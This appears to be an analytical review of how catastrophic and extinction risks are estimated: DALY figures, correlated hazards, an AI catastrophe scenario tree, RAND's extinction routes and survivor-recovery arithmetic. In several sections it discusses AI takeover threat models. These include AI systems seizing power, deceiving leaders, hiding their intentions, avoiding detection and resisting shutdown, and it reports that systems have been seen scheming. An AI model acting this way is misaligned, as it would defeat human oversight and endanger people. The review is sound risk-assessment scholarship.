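The AI figure of 10.4 billion DALYs is an average of outcomes that are far from it. If it came entirely from a 3.2% chance of extinction, there would be about a 97% chance of no loss and about a 3% chance of losing 328 billion DALYs. Someone who read the two figures as the likely harm from each threat would overestimate the most likely damage from AI and greatly underestimate the worst.

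The AI figure is also much less certain. Murray was asked about probabilities of extinction before the report came out, and said that it probably doesn't matter whether the figure is 1%, 5% or 10%, because the risk is real and people should take it seriously. For deciding whether AI belongs on the list, he is right. Any avoidable probability of extinction above about 0.3% is enough to pass the threshold of a billion DALYs. It matters a great deal for the comparison with other threats:

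| Avoidable chance of extinction | Expected DALYs | Compared with obesity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.3 billion | 6% |
| 1% | 3.3 billion | 14% |
| 3% | 9.8 billion | 43% |
| 5% | 16.4 billion | 71% |
| 7% | 23 billion | about equal |
| 10% | 32.8 billion | 142% |

The middle half of the AI experts' answers runs from 0.25% to 12%, which at 40 years per death gives 0.8 billion to 39 billion DALYs. The high end is almost fifty times the low end, compared with a factor of 1.4 for obesity. Choosing a different expert could easily reverse the order of the two threats without any new evidence about either. Using the median expert also tends to lower the result, because an expected value should use the average probability, which a few high answers can raise well above the median.

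Infobae reports that the commission did not intend its figures as a ranking. They can still help governments decide where to spend money, because avoidable harm is more relevant to that decision than total harm. Governments would also need to know the cost of each policy. Reducing obesity worldwide might cost far more than monitoring orders of synthetic DNA, in which case monitoring could be the better purchase despite its smaller benefit.

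DALYs also leave out much of what makes extinction different, because they count years lost by people who die but not the lives of people who would have been born later. El Espectador reports that part of the benefit attributed to education comes from lower birth rates, which mean fewer people in the future who could fall ill. Counting this as a benefit makes some sense for planning health services, but the same approach gives a strange result for extinction. If everyone died in 2050, the world would lose hundreds of billions of DALYs that year and none afterwards, because nobody would be left to get sick.

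### What "extinction potential" means

The commission says that malicious AI and nuclear war have extinction potential, meaning that either could, in some circumstances, end humanity before 2100. Like the RAND team's claim in the first section, this is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't require a high probability. The Lancet's editorial on the report describes the likelihood of both as low. The claim about nuclear war is disputed, since billions of people survive even in the worst famine models.

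The DALY figures can't settle such a dispute. The 133 million expected deaths from nuclear conflict could come from a 6.7% chance of a war that kills two billion people, or from a 1.6% chance of one that kills everyone. The expected deaths are the same, but humanity could recover only from the first. The commission therefore puts AI and nuclear war in a separate group at the top of its list, and advises giving extinction risks special attention even where their expected DALYs are lower than those of other threats.

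The commission found records of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and it considers international crises more dangerous than accidents or isolated attacks. For AI, however, it acknowledges that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has occurred, which is why CNN calls the AI estimate theoretical.

The commission and The Lancet plan to monitor the threats and publish regular updates. New measurements of people's weight and health can correct the obesity forecast. Laboratory trials and smaller AI incidents could help correct the AI estimate, but someone would still have to judge how much this evidence should change the estimated chance of a far larger disaster.

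## Models that combine several hazards

The formula in the first section adds hazards together as if each occurred separately. But hazards share causes, one can trigger another, and a single disaster can fall into two categories.

Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of striking during some period. If they are independent, the chance that both strike is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If they are strongly correlated, so that when one strikes the other has a 50% chance of striking too, the chance that both strike is 0.5%, fifty times higher.

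| Chance of the second disaster if the first happens | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Correlation makes it less likely that any disaster happens, because the disasters fall in fewer possible futures. Its effect on extinction depends on how much deadlier two disasters together are than one. Suppose one disaster kills everyone one time in 1,000 and two together do so one time in ten. The risk of extinction is then about 0.003% if the hazards are independent and 0.051% in the 50% row, or 17 times as high. If two disasters together were no deadlier than one, correlation would lower the risk by about a quarter.

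AI is a shared cause if the same advances make both pandemics and wars more likely, but this alone creates less correlation than one might expect. Suppose AI progresses quickly in half of all possible futures, and each hazard is ten times as likely in those futures as in the rest (1.8% compared with 0.18%, which keeps the average at 1%). The chance of both is then 0.017%, only about two-thirds higher than for independent hazards. For the chance of both to approach 0.5%, the shared cause would have to make both disasters very likely, or the first disaster would often have to trigger the second, as a nuclear war might trigger a famine. Many of the worst historical disasters had several causes, so base rates already include some of these effects.

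Hazards can also overlap because the same catastrophe is mistakenly counted under both. If forecasters give a 1% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI and 1% to one caused by an engineered pathogen, and half of the AI catastrophes they imagine involve such a pathogen, the total is 1.5% instead of 2%. The 50% row of the table has the same total, but here no second disaster makes the first one worse.

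### A tree of AI catastrophes

A 2023 scenario model avoids double counting by putting every AI catastrophe into exactly one category. It estimates an 11.7% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means AI that can do any economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional.

The modellers started with forecasts from the website Metaculus. In May 2023, its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying the two gives a 17% chance of a catastrophe due to an AI failure. The modellers then divided this by 65%, their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2070, which they based on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. This gave a 26% chance of such a catastrophe if AGI arrives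 by 2070.

They then described the circumstances of such a catastrophe with four questions. Is competition between AI companies or states intense? Does AI advance quickly from human level to far beyond it? Does one AI system dominate, or are there several? Do the systems try to do what their operators want? Each question has two possible answers, which gives 16 branches. For example, the modellers gave a 60% chance to intense competition, 50% to a fast advance in that case, 40% to several systems if both happened, and 80% to those systems not trying to do what their operators want. The probability of that branch is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 9.6%.

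For each branch, they judged how likely it was that loss of control caused the catastrophe, with answers from 1% to 70%, and how likely it was that humanity would never recover. Combining the branches gives:

| Cause | Share of AI catastrophes | Chance of no recovery | Chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 35% | 63% | 5.7% |
| Other causes | 65% | 35% | 6.0% |
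| All | 100% | 45% | 11.7% |

Other causes account for half of the total because they are nearly twice as common in the model but only a little more than half as likely to be permanent. The modellers put the chance of no recovery between 20% and 55% in every branch. They went no higher because they reasoned that people who still controlled an AI system would probably have some way to limit the damage, and no lower because engineered pandemics and nuclear war seemed so devastating.

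These other causes include existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and disinformation that stops countries from working together. They also include permanent dictatorship and a gradual loss of human values under competitive pressure, neither of which requires mass death. The modellers don't divide the 6% among these outcomes, so we can't use it to calculate how much AI amplifies any one hazard. For nuclear war, they cite an estimate by Rodriguez of a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and an 11% chance that one would cause a severe nuclear winter. Together these give about a 0.04% yearly chance of a severe nuclear winter from such an exchange. The modellers expect AI to raise the estimate considerably, but don't say by how much.

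Every input was a judgement. Metaculus users supplied two, Cotra's model informed a third, and the modellers chose the probabilities in the tree, the shares for loss of control and the chances of recovery. They used single values, not ranges, and relied on published work instead of interviewing researchers.

The result depends more on the chance of recovery than on the structure of the tree. If all 16 branches had counted equally, loss of control would have caused 29% of catastrophes instead of 35%. If only 10% of catastrophes from other causes were permanent, they would contribute 1.7% instead of 6.0%, and most of the existential risk would come from loss of control.

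The total also depends on the 65% probability given to AGI by 2070. Someone who put that probability at 90% would divide the same 17% by a larger number and get a total of about 8.5%. A higher probability of AGI would therefore make AGI look safer, unless the forecast of catastrophe also rose.

The first step may also not match the rest. Metaculus users treated nuclear war and biological disasters as alternatives to an AI failure, so they may have counted a nuclear war that AI made more likely as a nuclear catastrophe. If so, the 26% mostly covers failures of AI itself. The modellers assigned 65% of it to other causes, so they would have understated the risk from loss of control. They would also have left out many of the wars and pandemics they wanted to include.

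They took some reassurance from another Metaculus forecast, a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying this by 17% gives 12%, close to their own estimate. The two figures aren't comparable, because 12% is the chance by 2100 whether or not AGI arrives by 2070. If it does arrive by then, the chance is 26% × 68%, or 18%. Even a close match would have been weak evidence, because both calculations start from the same forecasts.

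### Disasters in quick succession

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, examines how many disasters it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction. The researchers wrote five scenarios that run to 2075: a long boom followed by a collapse, a climate disaster, AI beyond human control, synthetic organisms that escape from laboratories, and a third world war.

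They represented these scenarios with 19 indicators. Five measured science and technology, four governance, four business and the economy, three social conditions, and three health and the environment. The researchers extended past trends to 2075. When a disaster struck, they changed the growth rates by 50% for a high impact, 30% for a medium one and up to 10% for a low one. Most single disasters therefore slowed growth without reversing it. A high impact, for example, would cut an economy's growth from 3% a year to 1.5%. The effects lasted about a decade and were worst in the first five to seven years, following the pattern of the Great Depression.

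In these projections, the world economy recovered from any single disaster, usually within 25 years. When several disasters struck close together around mid-century, it had not recovered by 2075.

This second result follows largely from how the researchers combined the disasters. They merged the indicators into an index for each area of society, made the indices shrink instead of just grow more slowly, and allowed little rebound before 2075. For a "monster" scenario containing all the disasters, they made the damage another 10% to 30% worse. They did not model how one disaster leads to another. Because they allowed little rebound, the finding of little recovery is weak evidence about how a real society would cope.

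The paper also gives several answers to its main question. The summary says that three to five simultaneous disasters would be enough if they interacted modestly. The discussion says that five to seven would be needed if two disasters together only double the damage, and the conclusion says "two or more".

The modelled recovery from a single disaster is also doubtful. In the world war scenario, nuclear winter in 2070 cuts economic output to 80% below its 2025 level, but output is roughly back to the 2025 level by 2075. Taken literally, these figures would require growth of about 38% a year for five years, just after mass starvation.

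Economic output is also a poor measure of survival. In the scenario with AI beyond human control, output rises strongly, so a world where people have lost power over their future looks like a success. A shrinking economy does not necessarily mean that people are dying out. If output fell by 5% a year for 25 years, 28% would remain, roughly the size of the world economy around 1980, when more than four billion people were alive. The researchers acknowledge that even the monster scenario did not reach extinction, and they recommend adding deaths to future models.

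### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed a law that required the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The text of the law on GovInfo asks for a description of expected changes "both qualitatively and quantitatively". The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the evidence on six hazards:

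| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Constant |
| Climate change | Under 1% for more than 4°C of warming | Rising |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | More natural outbreaks expected, little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
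| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount |

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes the other dangers worse. AI has to act through weapons, infrastructure or human decisions to kill people, whereas an asteroid or a virus kills them directly. It could help a malicious person plan an attack, or fail in a system that people depend on. In a nuclear crisis, it could add to the dangers of false alarms and first strikes discussed earlier.

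They give no amplification factor for any of this. They call the risk deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the important causes fit together, what their probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. They cite surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 2% to 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, but present these figures as a guide to opinion and don't adopt them as estimates.

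They also found inadequate evidence that AI's effects would produce a global catastrophe within 30 years, and no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity in that time. This is a judgement about the evidence available in 2024, when GPT-4 was among their examples of a large language model. It isn't an estimate that the probability is low, since missing evidence would look the same whether the danger was large or small. (The RAND extinction study from the first section is separate and came later.)

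The rows of the table can't be added up, because AI acts through the other hazards and those hazards also affect one another. Willis and colleagues give several examples. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a country weakened by either might be unable to help deflect an asteroid. A warmer climate could bring people and animals into new contact and spread disease. AI could raise some of these risks and lower others. The researchers don't estimate the size of any of these interactions, but they conclude from them that governments should favour measures that help against many hazards at once, such as civil defence and stronger public institutions. Such measures are also useful when nobody knows which disaster will come first.

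### Bales's argument about simultaneous crises

The cascading-risk study assumes that disasters do more damage together than separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) suggests why they might. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

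To support the first claim, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. None of these requires a superintelligent machine that tries to conquer the world. He assumes that for the next few decades no single actor will dominate, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents won't pursue their goals without limit.

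His second claim rests mainly on society's ability to respond to problems, which he thinks AI could weaken in four ways. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that leaves governments less able to act. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what is wrong. Each would make every other harm more difficult to deal with, even if the harms were not directly connected.

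From there, Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe. A small group could use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Companies and governments, each afraid of falling behind its rivals, could hand over so many decisions to AI that humans no longer controlled society. Or AI systems could seize power deliberately, which would be easier if people had already given them control of important institutions and were too divided to resist. He accepts that there are reasons to doubt a takeover of today's society, but thinks they are weaker for a society already in crisis.

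The first two routes could end in permanent misery or lost potential without killing many people, so the argument is only partly about extinction. The third could lead to extinction, but Bales relies on other writers' arguments for why AI might seek power and adds only that a polycrisis would make power easier for AI to gain.

Bales wants to show that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, without claiming that any of it is likely, just as engineers examine how a space mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits and concentrates on cases where things go badly.

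A chain of plausible claims can be improbable as a whole. If each of his three claims had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 12.5%. At 10% each, it would be 0.1%. Many people would call a claim plausible at either probability, so the argument is compatible with very different estimates of risk.

Bales mentions the link to pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote, which says that a society less able to respond would be more vulnerable to both. A small loss of that ability could have a large effect. To use invented numbers, if health services normally contain 99 out of 100 dangerous outbreaks and overlapping crises reduced this to 95, five times as many would escape, even if AI caused no extra outbreaks. Nobody has measured how far AI might weaken such defences, and it might not weaken them at all. As Bales notes, a dramatic AI accident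 could persuade governments to regulate the technology more carefully, which would also reduce other harms.

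## From mass death to extinction

Overlapping crises could kill most people and still leave far more than the species needs to recover. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered how likely the survivors would be to die out within about a generation.

| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
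| 90% | 7.2 billion | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 7.9992 billion | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 7.99992 billion | 80,000 | Under 50% |
| 99.9999% | 7.999992 billion | 8,000 | Over 50% |

The second and third rows also assume wrecked infrastructure and a damaged climate, which would make extinction more likely. The last two rows assume neither. These estimates are personal judgements, based partly on popular books and interviews, and Rodriguez calls her work a first step.

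When mortality rises from 90% to 99.99%, the death toll grows by only 11%, but the number of survivors falls a thousandfold. A death toll is therefore a poor guide to how close a disaster comes to extinction. This is a problem for power laws, which researchers fit to death tolls. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.5 implies that 95% of wars that killed at least 7.2 billion people would kill all eight billion. Even with the exponent of 4 from Grilo's fit to the deadliest years, the share is 66%. These percentages depend only on the shape of the curve, which doesn't account for where the last survivors live or what they eat.

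### Reaching everyone

A pathogen that kills 99.99% of the people it infects would kill 99.99% of humanity only if it infected everyone. If 1% of people were never infected, about 81 million would survive, nearly all because they never caught it. Making the disease deadlier would hardly change that number.

In his review of extinction risks, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions of species between 1500 and 2008. Epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but many peoples survived, even though they also faced conquest and forced labour.

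Conditions would also differ from place to place. Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to think of a catastrophe that would have the same effects everywhere. A nuclear winter, for example, might end farming in the Northern Hemisphere but not everywhere in the Southern Hemisphere.

Even people who want to kill nearly everyone may want to survive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make anthrax weapons and attacked people with nerve agents, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had succeeded, the survivors would have been about as numerous as the group that RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks could revive the species.

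### Whether the survivors would recover

Rodriguez's estimate of the smallest population that could recover is even lower than Vermeer's, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from around 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but still grew rapidly. A population below the minimum would therefore be in more danger, but not certain to die out.

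Food would be less of a problem at first than one might expect. Stocks that feed eight billion people for one day could feed 800,000 for 27 years, if none spoiled and the survivors could reach them. A lot would rot, burn or be too far away, but Rodriguez thinks the remaining supplies would give people time to learn to farm and fish.

They might not learn in time. She describes fit, well-equipped members of European expeditions who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find or prepare the food around them. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed 99.99% of them too, 100,000 to 200,000 would remain.

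Survivors would probably live in scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of n groups has a probability p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them do is pⁿ. For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

| Groups | Each has a 99% chance of dying out | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 0.03% | effectively zero |
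| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 0.02% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% |

The bottom row looks worst because it gives a group of 100,000 the same chance of dying out as a group of 1,000. Rodriguez thinks larger groups would be safer. She would put the chance of dying out at 90% at most for a group of 10,000 and 80% at most for a group of 100,000. If eight groups each had an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of all eight dying out would be 17%.

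The assumption that groups survive or die independently matters more than any of these percentages. If there were a 2% chance of something that killed every group at once, such as a long global failure of harvests, the total risk would be at least 2%, however many groups there were. That would raise the risk in the middle row (90%) about a hundredfold. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect all survivors to some extent, and that correlation between groups would make her calculations too optimistic.

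Groups of survivors could also be too small to last on their own. If 800 groups were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each would be about 400 kilometres from its neighbours. Rodriguez expects they could find one another, but worries that fear of infection might keep them apart.

After the first generation, survivors who managed as well as early humans would have at most a 7% chance of dying out from natural causes in the next thousand years, using the loosest of the bounds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from the record of human survival, or 0.1% using the tightest. But that is a big assumption for a few scattered groups of former city dwellers. Rodriguez also leaves out any second catastrophe. The RAND team warned that even a population large enough to recover could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to any later catastrophe.

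### RAND's verdict on three routes

Vermeer and his colleagues published their study as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They expected their hypothesis, that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario, to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions on each route:

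| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way | Too few weapons for a population so dispersed |
| Pathogens | They couldn't rule it out or tell whether it was likely | Isolated communities, and the need to act after society collapsed |
| Deliberate warming | Yes, but AI's role was unclear | Chemical production on a huge scale, hidden from monitors |

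For nuclear war, the RAND team assumed that AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that this would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team took seriously the danger that AI could start such a war by deceiving leaders or gaining unauthorised control of weapons. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that the team ruled out extinction only because they thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause it.

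The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with almost 100% lethality. But they expected some people to isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to find and kill these people after most of its human helpers were dead, and by then the power stations and data centres it depended on would almost certainly have stopped working.

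In the team's view, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the planet uninhabitable. This was the closest the team came to disproving its hypothesis, but the result is stronger for the gases than for AI, since the team couldn't say what AI would contribute.

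They concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

If all four are necessary, the probability of extinction by these routes can't be higher than the probability of the least likely of the four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already seen AI systems scheme and deceive. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things.

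The team gave no probability of its own. Vermeer mentions forecasts of up to 10% for extinction from AI by 2100, and says he and his colleagues doubted that such numbers help governments make policy or reduce risk. Giving no probability was reasonable, since they had not studied whether AI would try to cause extinction. But readers can't tell whether "very hard" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and those would justify very different policies.

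### An adversary that keeps going

A plague does not search for the people it has missed, and neither does a famine. An intelligent adversary could. As an illustration, take 800 isolated groups and an adversary with a 10% chance each year of finding and destroying any one of them:

| Years of pursuit | Groups expected to remain | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 279 | effectively zero |
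| 50 | 4 | 2% |
| 75 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 98% |

Here the danger to each group stays the same every year, so humanity could look safe after the first ten years and still die out. After a natural disaster, ten years of survival might mean that humanity was safe, because the survivors would have got through the worst. Past disasters that struck once and ended are therefore a poor guide to the outcome here.

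The table assumes that no new groups form. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so survivors might outgrow their losses to an adversary that found only 1% of the groups each year. Extinction then depends on whether the adversary finds survivors faster than their population grows, and nobody has data on either rate.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI system could take control first and kill people later. It gives the example of the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly 0.01%, and led the country to surrender. All of RAND's routes would require killing a far larger share of the population.

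The example supports the claim that an attacker can win control without killing most people. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that intended to rule them. People who expected to be exterminated would have less reason to surrender and more reason to hide. An AI system might avoid this by concealing its intentions, but it would have to keep them hidden while it prepared to kill everyone.

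In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how pressure on humans might continue until almost nobody was left. They sort these futures by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. They assign a scenario that fits several categories to the first.

In the scenario where nobody intends to kill humans, robots take over nearly all work and some governments grant them legal rights. Humans become a small share of consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that would poison people doesn't harm machines. Humans protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and most starve within a few years.

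This conflicts with one of RAND's conclusions, that extinction would not be plausible unless someone was trying to cause it. RAND reached that conclusion about three routes, which did not include the loss of all farmland to machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes an AI system that alters the environment on a large scale and causes extinction through indifference. An estimate that starts from AI's intention to kill would omit both possibilities.

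The state scenario also involves continuing pressure. Rival countries program fleets of drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response crosses another line, leaders fear that stopping would look weak, and the drones keep fighting as the people they were built to defend die. In the company scenario, a robotics firm at war with governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff.

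None of these three scenarios includes a clear account of how the last people die. Critch and Tsimerman count an event as omnicide if it kills "all or almost all humans", and in each case they allow for survivors. If 0.01% survived, there would again be 800,000 people, and Rodriguez thinks such a population would probably recover if conditions allowed. Those conditions would depend on the machines. Survivors of the drone war might be able to rebuild once the fighting stopped, but people with no farmland might never be able to.

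Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction: in their framework, even a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. An argument that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop it, why nobody could adapt, and why no group would survive or recover. Evidence for one of these failures doesn't establish the others. A few survivors under the permanent control of machines would count as disempowered rather than extinct, and the two outcomes have different probabilities.

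### Physical and industrial obstacles

Sceptics reply that a hostile AI system would still have to do all this in the physical world. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by rogue AI is extremely unlikely, partly because such a system would face many physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene along the way. A commenter on the Observatory's article similarly objects that, although nobody can predict everything a superhuman system might think of, its tools would be limited, and the Observatory should be able to name a strategy that would work.

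The Observatory answers that a system in control could force people to do the work or hire them, and that AI need not limit itself to the three routes RAND chose. This would be a fair criticism if RAND had claimed to rule out extinction, but the team did not claim this. The Observatory's argument is also very hard to test, since one can always suppose that a sufficiently intelligent system would find another way.

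The most important obstacle may be that an AI system would lose the workers who keep its electricity and computers running if it killed most people early. It could survive without people if it waited until robots could do those jobs, but it would first need mines, factories and power stations that ran without human workers. At least three of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios assume that such an economy exists by then, and in two of them it arrives within about five years. Anyone who expects it to take fifty years should consider those scenarios much less likely this century.

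More time would also give people more opportunities to notice, so RAND's third requirement, avoiding detection, is harder to meet for thirty years than for one. But noticing would not help if people had already lost the ability to respond, or had built the automated economy themselves because it was profitable. For example, governments could see every solar panel in Critch and Tsimerman's first scenario and still fail to stop it.

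### What is known about q

The share of catastrophes that end in extinction, q, has two parts. If a is the share that kill everyone directly and d is the probability that survivors of the others later die out, then

q = a + (1 − a) × d

If a is 0.1% and d is 1%, for example, q is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from what happens after the disaster. If people could neither stop nor escape a persistent adversary, d would be close to 1 even if a were zero.

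History puts almost no limit on q, the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction. None of Steinhardt's seventeen strict catastrophes did, but if q had been 16%, humanity would still have had a 5% chance of surviving all seventeen. The upper limit on q should be even higher because of survivorship bias, since no one would be alive to study a history that ended in extinction.

Forecasts that cover both a catastrophe and extinction imply a value for q. Dividing the second probability by the first gives:

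| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Its probability | Extinction | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.1% | 0.4% | 19% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% die from any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All experts, 2022 | The same | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Engineered pandemic kills over a billion | 10% | 2% | 20% |

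These are ratios between group medians, so individual forecasters may not have believed them. They are also surprisingly high. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave 7.2 billion people, and Rodriguez estimates that the survivors would probably recover even if it killed 99.99%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a one in 10,000 chance that a pandemic from a laboratory accident would cause extinction, which is up to 3,000 times lower than the figures in the table.

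Forecasters may have failed to think about how many people would survive. For AI, another possible explanation is that they had in mind a system that either fails early or defeats all resistance. Most catastrophes would then either be fairly small or kill everyone. A high q would make sense for loss of control in that case, but not for a war or an epidemic that AI had only made more likely.

The physical evidence allows only rough distinctions. For nuclear war alone, a is probably close to zero, though d is uncertain because of the damage to farming. For engineered pathogens and extreme warming, nobody has shown that a must be zero. None of these studies measures how often an attempt would succeed.

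Making a historical hazard more frequent raises m and leaves q unchanged. Making it deadlier may not change q much. If a disease that would have killed 2% of humanity became ten times as deadly, it would kill 20%, and 6.4 billion people would survive. To raise q, AI would have to help a disaster reach isolated people, prevent the survivors from recovering, or pursue those survivors.

The average q can fall as disasters become more common. Suppose that without AI, one epidemic in 100,000 would cause extinction, and that AI leads to four more epidemics for each one that would have happened anyway. If all the extra epidemics come from amateurs copying known viruses that cannot kill everyone, the average q drops to one in 500,000 and the risk of extinction stays the same. But if one in a hundred of the extra epidemics comes from a state weapons programme, and each of those has a 1% chance of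 killing everyone, the risk is 41 times as high. Epidemics become five times as frequent in both cases, so a forecast of their frequency would be the same for both.

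## Limits that all the estimates share

### Survivorship in the historical record

The historical record cannot include a human extinction, because no one would have survived to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of such events.

In their example, every period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. Most worlds with many eruptions have no survivors, so the people left to count eruptions tend to live in worlds that had few. If people survived a given period, the chance that it contained an eruption is

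(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. He argues that long survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose, for example, that survivors look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption, with a 10% chance of surviving any eruption in both cases.

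| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Which the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 280 to 1 |
| The survivors find exactly one eruption | 10% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 4 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues' argument relies on the second row, but the first row far outweighs it, so the evidence overall favours the rate that the survivors observed.

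Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and would exist whatever had happened here. She would conclude that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that a human with the same record has essentially the same evidence. He expects this step to be controversial, and philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. If his argument is right, the upper limit of 16% on q from Steinhardt's seventeen catastrophes doesn't need to be raised to correct for survivorship.

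The bound on natural extinction holds up even if Thomas is wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the bias by assuming that a species must develop science before it can study its own past. If science arises by chance at a constant rate, the correction less than doubles the bound, however low the rate. If extinctions were frequent, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have only a short past to study. The record would be uninformative only if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a different concern from Seth Baum, that the bound does not account for how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

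For wars, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* treats survivorship bias as negligible before 1960, because until then a conflict had almost no chance of affecting all of humanity. The bias could matter more for the nuclear age, but a commenter in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* agrees that it is a less appealing explanation for the long peace if many people would survive a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war had been 1% a year for 80 years, the chance of avoiding one would be 45%. If a war left three billion people alive instead of eight billion, and we weight each possible history by its population, 68% of people would live in a history without a war. That distortion is modest, and on Thomas's view no correction is needed.

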